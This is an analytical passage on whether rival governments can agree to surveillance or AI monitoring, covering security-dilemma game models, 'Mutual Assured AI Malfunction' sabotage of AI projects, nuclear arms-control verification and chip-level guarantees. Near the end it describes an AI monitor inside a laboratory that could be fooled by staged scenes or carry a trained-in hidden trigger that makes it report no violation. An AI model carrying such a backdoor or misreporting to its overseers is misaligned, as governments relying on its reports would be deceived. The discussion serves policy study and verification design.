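| **Defensive measures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves |

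Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the world in the top right, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies and mobile guns can do both. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world. Its leaders believed that a quick attack would win, so each had a reason to mobilize before the others. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that Europe could have enjoyed the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. They acted on their mistaken belief in the summer of 1914, and governments would likewise respond to what they feared a rival's surveillance system could do, whether or not it could do it.

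Nuclear weapons are hard to place in the table because no state can defend its cities against a large missile attack, yet an attacker whose victim can still retaliate will be destroyed in turn. Jervis therefore treats secure retaliation as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. When both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to match every weapon the other builds.

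This reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". In Jervis's scheme, missile defenses for a country's cities are offensive because they would let that country attack without fear of retaliation. The ability to find the other side's missile submarines is also offensive.

### Where a surveillance system falls

Jervis classes fortifications and systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive because they cannot occupy anyone's land. A network of cameras on a country's own streets seems to belong in the same group, and a neighbouring state would probably prefer it to a new tank division.

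The same sensors and databases serve policing, espionage and military targeting. Software that recognizes a plotter's face at a railway station can also identify a foreign intelligence officer and the people he meets. A drone that can find a hidden laboratory can also find a hidden missile launcher. Police can use location records to find where a suspect sleeps, and an enemy air force could use them to locate generals at night.

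Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued over a similar problem. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could recognize the clear cases even without a fine line between them. Surveillance has clear cases too. A detector that responds only to a particular pathogen is of little use to a bomber crew, but universal surveillance requires something much closer to a live map of everyone's movements, which would be of great use to them.

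Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would put a transmitting camera on everyone. Taken literally, that includes the crews of missile submarines and mobile launchers, whose safety depends on nobody knowing where they are. Jervis considers finding the submarines the hardest problem for a state that wants to protect its cities from retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing rivalry over advanced AI, includes a "transparent ocean" and the ability to locate every mobile launcher among the "superweapons" that AI might make possible. A worldwide monitoring system that covered soldiers and sailors would let anyone who could read its data locate both the submarines and the launchers.

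Governments could exempt their armed forces from surveillance, but this would also exempt a biological weapons laboratory on a military base and any disturbed scientist who worked there. That would be a serious gap if one release of a pathogen could kill billions.

A purely domestic system therefore seems to belong in the top right of the table. Neighbouring states cannot be sure what it is for, but they can safely wait to find out as long as their own forces can retaliate. A shared worldwide system could push nuclear powers into the doubly dangerous world by exposing the retaliatory forces that make waiting safe. This is awkward for Bostrom's proposal, because the worldwide version is the one that closes the gaps a lone attacker might slip through.

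The weapon itself may also worsen the security dilemma. Retaliation deters a government only if the victim can tell who attacked. If almost anyone could make a devastating bomb or pathogen, a hostile government could give one to a few agents and blame private fanatics. The secure retaliation Jervis relied on would then deter much less, even if every submarine stayed hidden.

### A game between two governments

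A simple game shows how two governments could both prefer mutual monitoring and still refuse it. Suppose each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to open its territory to a shared monitoring system. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| | The other government opens | The other government stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 4 | 0 |
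| **Stay closed** | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both open, because together they can catch attackers in either country. A government that opens alone does worst, because it has shown its rival where everything is while plotters can still work unobserved across the border. If both stay closed, they keep their secrets and live with the danger. The governments rank the outcomes in the same order as players in a stag hunt.

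If *p* is the chance that the other government opens, opening is worth 4*p* on average and staying closed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Opening is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. Two governments that each put the other's chance of opening at 60 per cent will both stay closed, although each would prefer that both open. Each will then take the other's refusal as evidence that its suspicion was correct.

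The threshold is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is what a government loses by opening when the other stays closed (here 2 − 0 = 2) and *b* is what it gains by opening when the other opens too (here 4 − 3 = 1).

Suppose opening alone does less damage, and is worth 1 instead of 0. Then *a* falls to 1 and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and that at worst an exploited state could lose its sovereignty. In his version of the stag hunt, a man who will starve unless he eats today may take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A large country that could survive a betrayal is freer to risk cooperating, but a small one beside a hostile neighbour may be unable to take that risk, however much it wants the monitoring to succeed.

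The result changes if staying closed alone is worth 5. That could happen if a government gained a decisive military advantage by watching a rival that could not watch it back. Staying closed is then worth 5 instead of 4 if the other side opens, and 2 instead of 0 if it does not. Staying closed is therefore better whatever the value of *p*, so reassurance is useless. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up with 2, when they could have had 4 by opening.

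Jervis notes that players who meet repeatedly are more likely to cooperate, because each can respond to what the other did last time, and governments can divide a large bargain into small steps so that no single betrayal is ruinous. The one-off game fits best where a betrayal cannot be undone. For example, if shared data reveals the location of a command bunker, a rival will still know where the bunker is after the government stops sending data.

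### The last country to join

The United Nations has 193 member states. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of joining a surveillance agreement, the chance that all of them would join would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. On average, about two would stay out. For full membership to be more likely than not, each state's chance of joining would have to be above 99.6 per cent, and for a 90 per cent chance of full membership, it would have to be about 99.95 per cent.

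Membership would also have to last. If all 193 states joined and each had a one in a thousand chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that none had left after ten years would be about one in seven.

Governments' decisions are correlated. Allies consult one another, small states follow large ones, and a frightening event affects many governments at once. This correlation makes it more likely that every state will join. If all 193 governments always made the same choice, and each had a 0.99 probability of joining, all would join 99 per cent of the time. The 14 per cent figure, which assumes independent decisions, is therefore too pessimistic if countries tend to make similar choices.

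Rivalry can also have the opposite effect, leading some governments to refuse because others have joined. A state may see an agreement as its enemy's project, decide that the system already protects it well enough without its participation, or hold out for concessions. Jervis observes that whoever can credibly threaten to wreck a valuable arrangement can exploit those who depend on it, as de Gaulle did when he threatened to break up the Common Market. The last country outside a surveillance system would have a very strong bargaining position, since everyone else's investment would depend on its signature. In the extreme case, one or two countries would always stay out, with every country equally likely to be among them. Each would still join 99 per cent of the time, but all 193 would never join together.

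Great powers could press smaller countries to join by withholding trade, aid or military protection. This would make those countries more likely to join, and might make many refusals very unlikely. But the chance that every country joins can never be higher than the chance that the least willing one does. If one nuclear-armed state had a 50 per cent chance of joining, the chance of complete membership would be at most 50 per cent, even if the other 192 countries were certain to join.

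A country's absence from the surveillance system matters most if a single release of the weapon is enough to cause a global catastrophe. If the threat were bombs that each destroy one city, surveillance in 191 of 193 countries would be excellent coverage, unless plotters could easily move to the other two.

### The hegemonic shortcut

If agreement is so hard, one country might try to become strong enough to impose surveillance on the rest. Bostrom would accept this route, but other governments would see the attempt and could act before it succeeded.

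Nobody is close to such a position now. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its binding decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in 2025, already refer to AI superpowers in the plural. They expect national power to depend increasingly on advanced AI chips, which are made mostly in Taiwan, where tensions could disrupt production. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers the possibility that the leading American and Chinese projects might be equally advanced. A hegemon could still emerge, but whoever tried to become one would face armed rivals from the start.

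Hendrycks and colleagues argue that highly advanced AI could allow one state to escape this balance. It would then have a "strategic monopoly", with complete dominance over its rivals. They also warn that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Their paper is about AI projects and does not discuss imposing surveillance to stop lone attackers. The argument still applies, because a government able to force inspectors into Moscow, Beijing or Washington would have something very like a strategic monopoly.

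Rivals would have little reason to trust a state's promise to use universal surveillance only against black balls. A state strong enough to enforce such a limited mandate could also change it, and its next leader might want to.

Governments have considered preventive strikes over smaller threats. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, who had told the House of Lords in 1945 that only an international authority could control the bomb, later proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

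Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 if the bid for hegemony succeeds, and 20 if it strikes to stop the bid, counting the risk of retaliation. If the strike would certainly work, the rival has a reason to strike whenever it thinks the bid has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. If it could stop the bid by secret sabotage and lose only 5, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a bid might provoke an attack long before it was likely to succeed.

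Once a surveillance system was protecting everyone from an easily made pathogen, a rival that destroyed it would expose its own population as well. It would be safer for the rival to act while the system was still being built.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of stability on this temptation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. A state that races towards dominance through AI threatens its rivals whether it loses control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which would leave them at its mercy. They argue that rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and that a government that expects this will not begin.

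The methods escalate in steps, starting with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade the training process, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. A state that needed to go further could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

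Burying the data centre would not offer much protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could interfere during the years of construction.

They conclude that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers and requires no long treaty negotiations. To maintain it, however, they want governments to make clear which actions will provoke which responses, keep large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify those centres. They model this agreement on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation.

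*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race between states to build AI with general human-level abilities, regards deterrence as promising but flawed. It argues that sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good. Sabotage would also risk military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

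The last of these objections is the most serious. Hendrycks and colleagues urge governments to improve their cyberattacks so that states can rely on the lower rungs of the ladder and avoid using the upper ones. Better computer security removes some of those lower rungs. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that protecting a project well enough to stop such attacks is prohibitively difficult. But they also want AI developers to guard their systems much better against thieves and terrorists, and many of the same measures would keep out a rival's saboteurs.

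The objection that sabotage only slows a project is weaker, because delay may be worth having. *Against racing to AGI* itself grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. It considers the threat most worth making if there were good evidence that a catastrophe was near or that an adversary was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Deterrence also requires a line that states can recognize, and Hendrycks and colleagues list setting escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no clear test of success. The line would be even harder to draw for surveillance. A very large data centre is visible from space, but a government seeking control through surveillance could gradually gain influence over its neighbours' police by selling them cameras and software and offering to store their data. No single contract would look like a bid for world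 power. Rivals might miss the danger until it was too late, or mistake ordinary trade for a threat and sabotage a system that threatened nobody.

Even if MAIM works perfectly, it does not provide the protection Bostrom wants. It preserves a world of several powers by stopping any state that tries to dominate the others, so universal surveillance would still require those powers' consent.

### When rivals fear the same people

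The argument so far treats the two governments as the main danger to each other. In a world with Type-1 vulnerabilities, both also have reason to fear private attackers, and this can change what each government wants.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a plan for mutual sabotage, but they also argue that all nations have an interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists. They note that great powers have long denied terrorists fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents, and they suggest tracking AI chips in a similar way. Rivals that threaten one another's data centres could still cooperate against smugglers.

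The two-government game can include this shared danger. Suppose that a pathogen could be made in any country that is not open to monitoring, and that one release would harm both governments equally. Let *d* be the expected harm to each. Only opening both countries removes this harm, so *d* is subtracted from the payoffs in the other three outcomes. A government now gets −*d* if it opens alone, 3 − *d* if it alone stays closed, and 2 − *d* if both stay closed. The loss from opening alone, *a*, is still 2, but the gain from joining a partner who has opened, *b*, rises from 1 to 1 + *d*, so the threshold becomes 2 ÷ (3 + *d*).

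With no shared danger this is 2/3, as before. If *d* is 3 it falls to 1/3, and if *d* is 17 it falls to 1/10. Where staying closed alone was originally worth 5, closing was always the better choice, but once *d* is greater than 1, each government prefers to open if the other does. At *d* = 3, it prefers to open if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. A sufficiently frightening weapon can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which gives considerable support to Bostrom's view that agreement is possible without a hegemon.

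The governments would have to believe in the danger, though. Before any attack has happened, one of them may estimate that *d* is close to zero and suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to get its sensors across the border. A government might also think its own people would survive a pandemic better than its rival's.

Shared fear also does not reduce the harm to a country that opens alone. If doing so exposed its missile submarines, *a* might be 20 instead of 2. A shared danger of 9 would make *b* equal to 10, and the threshold would be 20 ÷ 30, which is back to 2/3. The threshold therefore depends on how large the danger from private attackers is compared with the harm from revealing military secrets. The great powers hold most of the sensitive secrets, so a small country without nuclear weapons may find it much easier to open than the countries urging it to do so.

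Great powers have claimed a right to supervise small ones before. Jervis describes the reasoning of Metternich, the Austrian statesman who dominated European diplomacy after Napoleon. Metternich held that every state was sovereign in its internal affairs, so no state might interfere in another's. But a mistake inside one state could disturb its neighbours, and he counted that disturbance as a kind of interference. He concluded that the rulers of great powers had a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states, in the name of everyone's independence. The claim that a country endangers the world by refusing to monitor its citizens rests on much the same argument.

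Jervis explains the doctrine by Austria's position. Strong powers surrounded it, and a revolution abroad could encourage one at home. Britain rejected the doctrine because, as an island with stable politics, it could ignore most disturbances on the Continent. A pathogen that spread worldwide would put every country in Austria's position. Governments that now defend their neighbours' right to be left alone might come to agree with Metternich, and a small state that refused to join would then have little support.

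But Metternich's rule applied to smaller states, and gave no one the right to supervise a great power. Supervision also brings influence, which other great powers may resent. Beijing would see a country that accepted American monitoring equipment as an addition to the American alliance, and Washington would be just as alarmed by a country that accepted Chinese equipment. Pressure might therefore produce two large surveillance systems instead of one. Together they could cover almost every country, and the two sides would not need to exchange recordings if each reliably caught the plotters in its own system. But each side would still need some way of knowing that the other was looking for plotters and was not hiding a weapons programme of its own.

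## The case that rivals can monitor one another without a hegemon

Some political theorists think rival governments could check one another's promises without anyone ruling over them. This would require far less access than Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, because each state would show the others only enough to prove it was keeping a particular promise. Most of the evidence comes from eighty years of attempts to control nuclear weapons.

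### Mutual restraint without a ruler

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes a shift among thinkers who believe that nuclear weapons make a new world order necessary. The early ones thought it had to be a world state, while more recent ones want deep arms control and the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. Deudney supports the newer position. In his book *Bounding Power* (2007), he treats both anarchy and world government as dangers. Under anarchy, nothing stops states from destroying one another, but a government strong enough to stop them could become a tyranny that nobody could resist. He wants states to restrain one another instead, much as the branches of a constitutional government do.

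In an interview with Deudney, the political theorist Luis Cabrera gave the book's example of a global agency that holds part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons. A president would need the agency's part to launch, and the agency could launch nothing by itself.

Deudney's main historical model is the United States before the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. That arrangement lasted about seventy years and ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The American states also shared a language, a constitution and a recent revolution, so their example is weak evidence of what the United States and China could manage.

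Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, reports that Deudney bases his hope on the interest in physical survival that all states share, whatever their ideology. Deudney thinks governments are far more likely to agree to verified cuts in their weapons than to create a central body with decisive military power. But he expects them to carry on with their existing policies, so he claims only that mutual restraint is easier to reach than a world state.

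In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig asks whether a world state is necessary. According to Lewis-Jones, Craig is sympathetic to Deudney's plan but concludes that a single authority must control all the weapons of war. Craig thinks the great powers would have to create this authority by compromise, before a nuclear war makes it too late. He and Deudney disagree about whether restraint can last when no one can punish a state that abandons it.

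### What the nuclear inspectors saw

The first plan for controlling atomic energy would have required more access than any agreement since. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would fail, because the same uranium and plants can be used to produce either power or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then not have to guess the purpose of a national enrichment plant, because any such plant would be a violation.

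Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first, and objected to losing the veto and to the inspectors' powers. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and no inspections took place under it. It failed in large part because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb.

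Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, attach seals and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, before a state could turn it into a bomb.

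These safeguards have worked much better on declared material than on secret plants. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared stocks at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and at undeclared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it open more places to inspectors and let them test for traces of nuclear material.

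In North Korea the inspectors did catch the cheating. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But nobody could make the government stop. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Most non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, partly because most never wanted them and because the treaty gives them access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors visit power stations and research reactors, where they see few military secrets. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes don't have to accept the same oversight. The inspections are therefore weak evidence about what great powers would accept from one another.

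President Eisenhower suggested in July 1955 that the Americans and the Soviets photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed this "Open Skies" proposal as espionage. American spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union without permission the next year, and from 1960 satellites took over much of the photography.

A treaty based on Eisenhower's idea came into force in 2002 and grew to 34 members. During observation flights, officers from the country being photographed rode on the plane and checked its cameras. The treaty limited how sharp the photographs could be, and any member could obtain copies. Members made more than 1,500 flights and could see troops, vehicles and bases. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia left the following year. The flights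 had been acceptable partly because the two largest members learned little from them that they couldn't learn from their own satellites, which also made the treaty easy to abandon.

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. From 2011 it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, often at short notice, and the two governments regularly exchanged data on their forces. The San Antonio Observer, a local newspaper, reports a total of more than 328 inspections and 25,000 notifications.

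*The End of New START* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) describes how this system broke down. Both countries stopped inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits but stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. For three years in a row, the State Department could not confirm that Russia was complying with the warhead limit.

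Satellites and other intelligence still revealed a good deal. *The Aftermath* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites American reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have deployed slightly too many warheads during parts of 2024. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. That uncertainty matters because each country could roughly double its deployed arsenal by loading its missiles and bombers to capacity.

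New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year without verification, and President Trump called this a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that the two governments were not negotiating new limits. China had refused to take part in disarmament talks because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

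In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the leaders' declaration.

New START's inspections worked for nine years between two governments that distrusted each other, which is good evidence for Deudney. They ended because of a pandemic and then a war over Ukraine, not a technical failure. But this also means that better technology would not have saved them. Craig's doubt about restraint without an enforcer looks justified, since either government could stop the inspections over an unrelated dispute.

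### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements that would let states save money by having fewer weapons. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same transparency may help a rival win a war.

In their formal model, an agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies two conditions. First, the chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating. Suppose a government gains *G* if it secretly breaks the agreement and nobody notices, and loses *L* if the other side finds out. If *q* is the chance of detection, the government will comply only if *qL* is at least (1 − *q*)*G*, which means that *q* must be at least *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). Second, the inspections must do the government less military harm than the agreement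 saves it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains 40 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. To deter cheating, inspectors need an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Suppose they can achieve this only by visiting 80 of the country's 100 military sites, and each visit does a quarter of a point of harm by revealing what a rival could bomb. The total harm is 20. If avoiding an arms race saves the country only 15, it will refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat.

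If the forbidden weapon were so large that inspectors could achieve the same 80 per cent by visiting 40 sites, the harm would fall to 10 and both conditions would hold. States should therefore find it easier to limit weapons that are conspicuous, or that inspectors can count without learning how to destroy them.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

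Iraq had to admit UN inspectors after its defeat in 1991, but giving them complete access would also have shown the United States where to strike. American intelligence agencies did use the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Saddam's obstruction was therefore not proof that he still had the forbidden weapons, though many governments treated it as proof.

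Between the wars, the naval powers limited their battleships, which are hard to build in secret, but failed to limit armies and aircraft. This fits the theory, but Germany's demand for equal forces and Hitler's rise to power would have made a land agreement very difficult however good the inspections were.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union long refused inspections on its soil. The superpowers reached their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count launchers. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much closer inspection in a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. American inspectors then watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. How much a government will let a rival see evidently depends on what it expects the rival to do with the information.

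Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear powers keep their arsenals because the weapons have become part of how they see themselves, even though deterrence puts their survival at risk. If so, they would refuse to disarm even if inspection were perfect. On Coe and Vaynman's account, by contrast, many more agreements would be possible if states could prove compliance without revealing anything else.

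### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

New START used a simple method of this kind. Before an inspection, the host country's crew covered the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count the covered objects without seeing a warhead's design. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a more ambitious device that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light, but the governments never put it into use.

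Structured transparency extends this approach to data. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask and colleagues point out that such a system has to protect the information that goes in and assure everyone that it is genuine. It has to do the same for the answer that comes out, and somebody has to control who may change the arrangement.

Suppose that two governments agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless they notify each other. One of them has a data centre with 50,000 AI chips, and its rival wants to know whether a training run there is below the limit. They could proceed as follows:

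1. Each chip keeps a log of its work and signs it with a secret digital key, so that anyone can detect a later alteration.
2. Every hour the operator sends the rival a "hash", a short string of characters computed from the logs. The rival cannot reconstruct the logs from it, but the operator cannot swap in different logs without producing a different hash.
3. After thirty days the operator loads the logs into a computer that both governments have examined. The computer checks the signatures and hashes and confirms that it has a log from every registered chip.
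4. The computer adds up the operations. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 2,592,000 seconds, the total is about 5.2 × 10²⁵.
5. It sends both governments the single word "below" and erases its copy of the logs.

The rival learns only that the run is within the limit, not how the model works, what data the developers used or the exact total. If the run continued at the same rate for sixty days, the total would be just over 10²⁶ and the answer would change to "above".

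The governments would have to fix the question in advance. If the rival could keep asking about different limits, twenty yes-or-no answers could place the total in one of about a million narrow bands.

The cryptography also cannot detect chips that are missing from the register. The rival has to trust that no second data centre exists, or look for one by other means. It has to trust that the chips record their work correctly, and that the operator has not split one large run into several and labelled them as separate projects. Both governments have to trust the computer that does the adding. This is much less to check than the whole contents of a data centre, but a cheat needs only one of these assumptions to be false.

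Many promises cannot be verified by calculation. To find out whether a biological laboratory was secretly making weapons, an inspector might have to read its notebooks and watch its staff. A human inspector would remember any commercial or military secrets he saw, but an AI monitor could study the same material and then have its memory erased.

Two governments might agree on an AI model and install an exact copy on an isolated computer inside the laboratory being monitored. The model would examine the laboratory's records and video and give one of a few permitted answers, such as "no violation found" or "send inspectors". The host government would then wipe or destroy the computer. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), by Nasim Rahaman and colleagues, tested a commercial version of this idea. In its simulated market, AI agents read information before deciding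 whether to buy it, and kept only what they bought. The experiment shows that the arrangement can work between software agents, but it did not involve a government trying to hide a weapon.

The host's problem is easier because it can guard the building, inspect the one-word answer and destroy the computer. The foreign government has to trust that the monitor saw everything relevant, and that the model running in the laboratory is the one it approved. The host might also stage harmless scenes for the cameras, or plant documents that it knows will mislead the model. Either government might have trained a hidden trigger into the model, such as a symbol on a wall that makes it report no violation.

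Erasing the monitor's memory also destroys the evidence. If the monitor reported a violation, the host could claim the report was wrong, and nobody could check it against the original data. The governments would need further verification, perhaps by a monitor from a different developer or by human inspectors. The host would then face the exposure it had hoped to avoid, but only in disputed cases.

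### Checking AI agreements through chips

AI chips look like a promising place to begin monitoring, because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of them and only a few companies can make them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to put a second processor beside each AI chip. This "guarantee processor" could prove what the chip had been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering.

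A government would worry that the processor's designer had built in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival states might design the processor together and have to justify every choice to each other. If that required too much cooperation, each of two blocs could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two disagreed. Enclosures from different blocs might also be nested. Neither bloc could then use its own backdoor without the other's processor interfering, and a third country could trust the device as long as the two blocs were not colluding.

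The factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, a resident representative from each major bloc, and random assignment of chips to testing centres and customers. Inspectors would closely examine perhaps one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one.

At the same rate, the chance is over 99 per cent for 5,000 altered devices but less than 10 per cent for 100. This suits an agreement about training very large models, because a cheat would need many altered chips. It does much less to stop someone from stealing a finished model, since Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device might be enough for that. They also accept that malicious people could probably still get small amounts of computing power outside the system.

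China has already treated the idea of a controllable chip as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Members of Congress had introduced a bill that May to require them, mainly to stop the smuggling of more powerful chips into China. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

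The US government saw location tracking as a way to enforce an export rule, but the Chinese government saw a chip that disclosed its position to a rival as a means of spying, and one that could disable itself as a means of sabotage. China may also have had commercial reasons to complain, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's more advanced H200 chips while the country built up its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

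The tracking proposal would have let one government check on the other and given the other nothing in return. The arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe is reciprocal, which would answer part of the Chinese objection. However, it would require American and Chinese engineers to put their processors into the same devices while each government is trying to depend less on the other's chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

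The United States and China announced regular talks on AI in late September 2026. They used different names for the talks because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". But the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) agree that the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

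Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for such a channel to work, each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. These would probably include an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thought the channel might survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

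In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

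VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included that understanding. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

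The dialogue had produced a promise of a warning channel and an oral understanding about military AI, but neither lets either government check what the other is doing. A warning channel could still prevent a war if an AI system accidentally caused damage that looked like a deliberate attack, but only if the government responsible chose to admit the accident. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the present relationship would allow.

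### Thousands of buildings, billions of people

The IAEA applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites. New START covered a few dozen bases. An agreement about the largest AI models would mean watching chip factories and large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The nuclear record supports the view that rivals can monitor places like these, at least while both governments want the agreement to last.

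It gives very little support to the idea that rivals could monitor each other's whole populations. No great power has let a rival watch its citizens in their homes, and Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests why. Such monitoring would reveal more to the rival with every person it covered, and most of those people are doing nothing that the agreement forbids.

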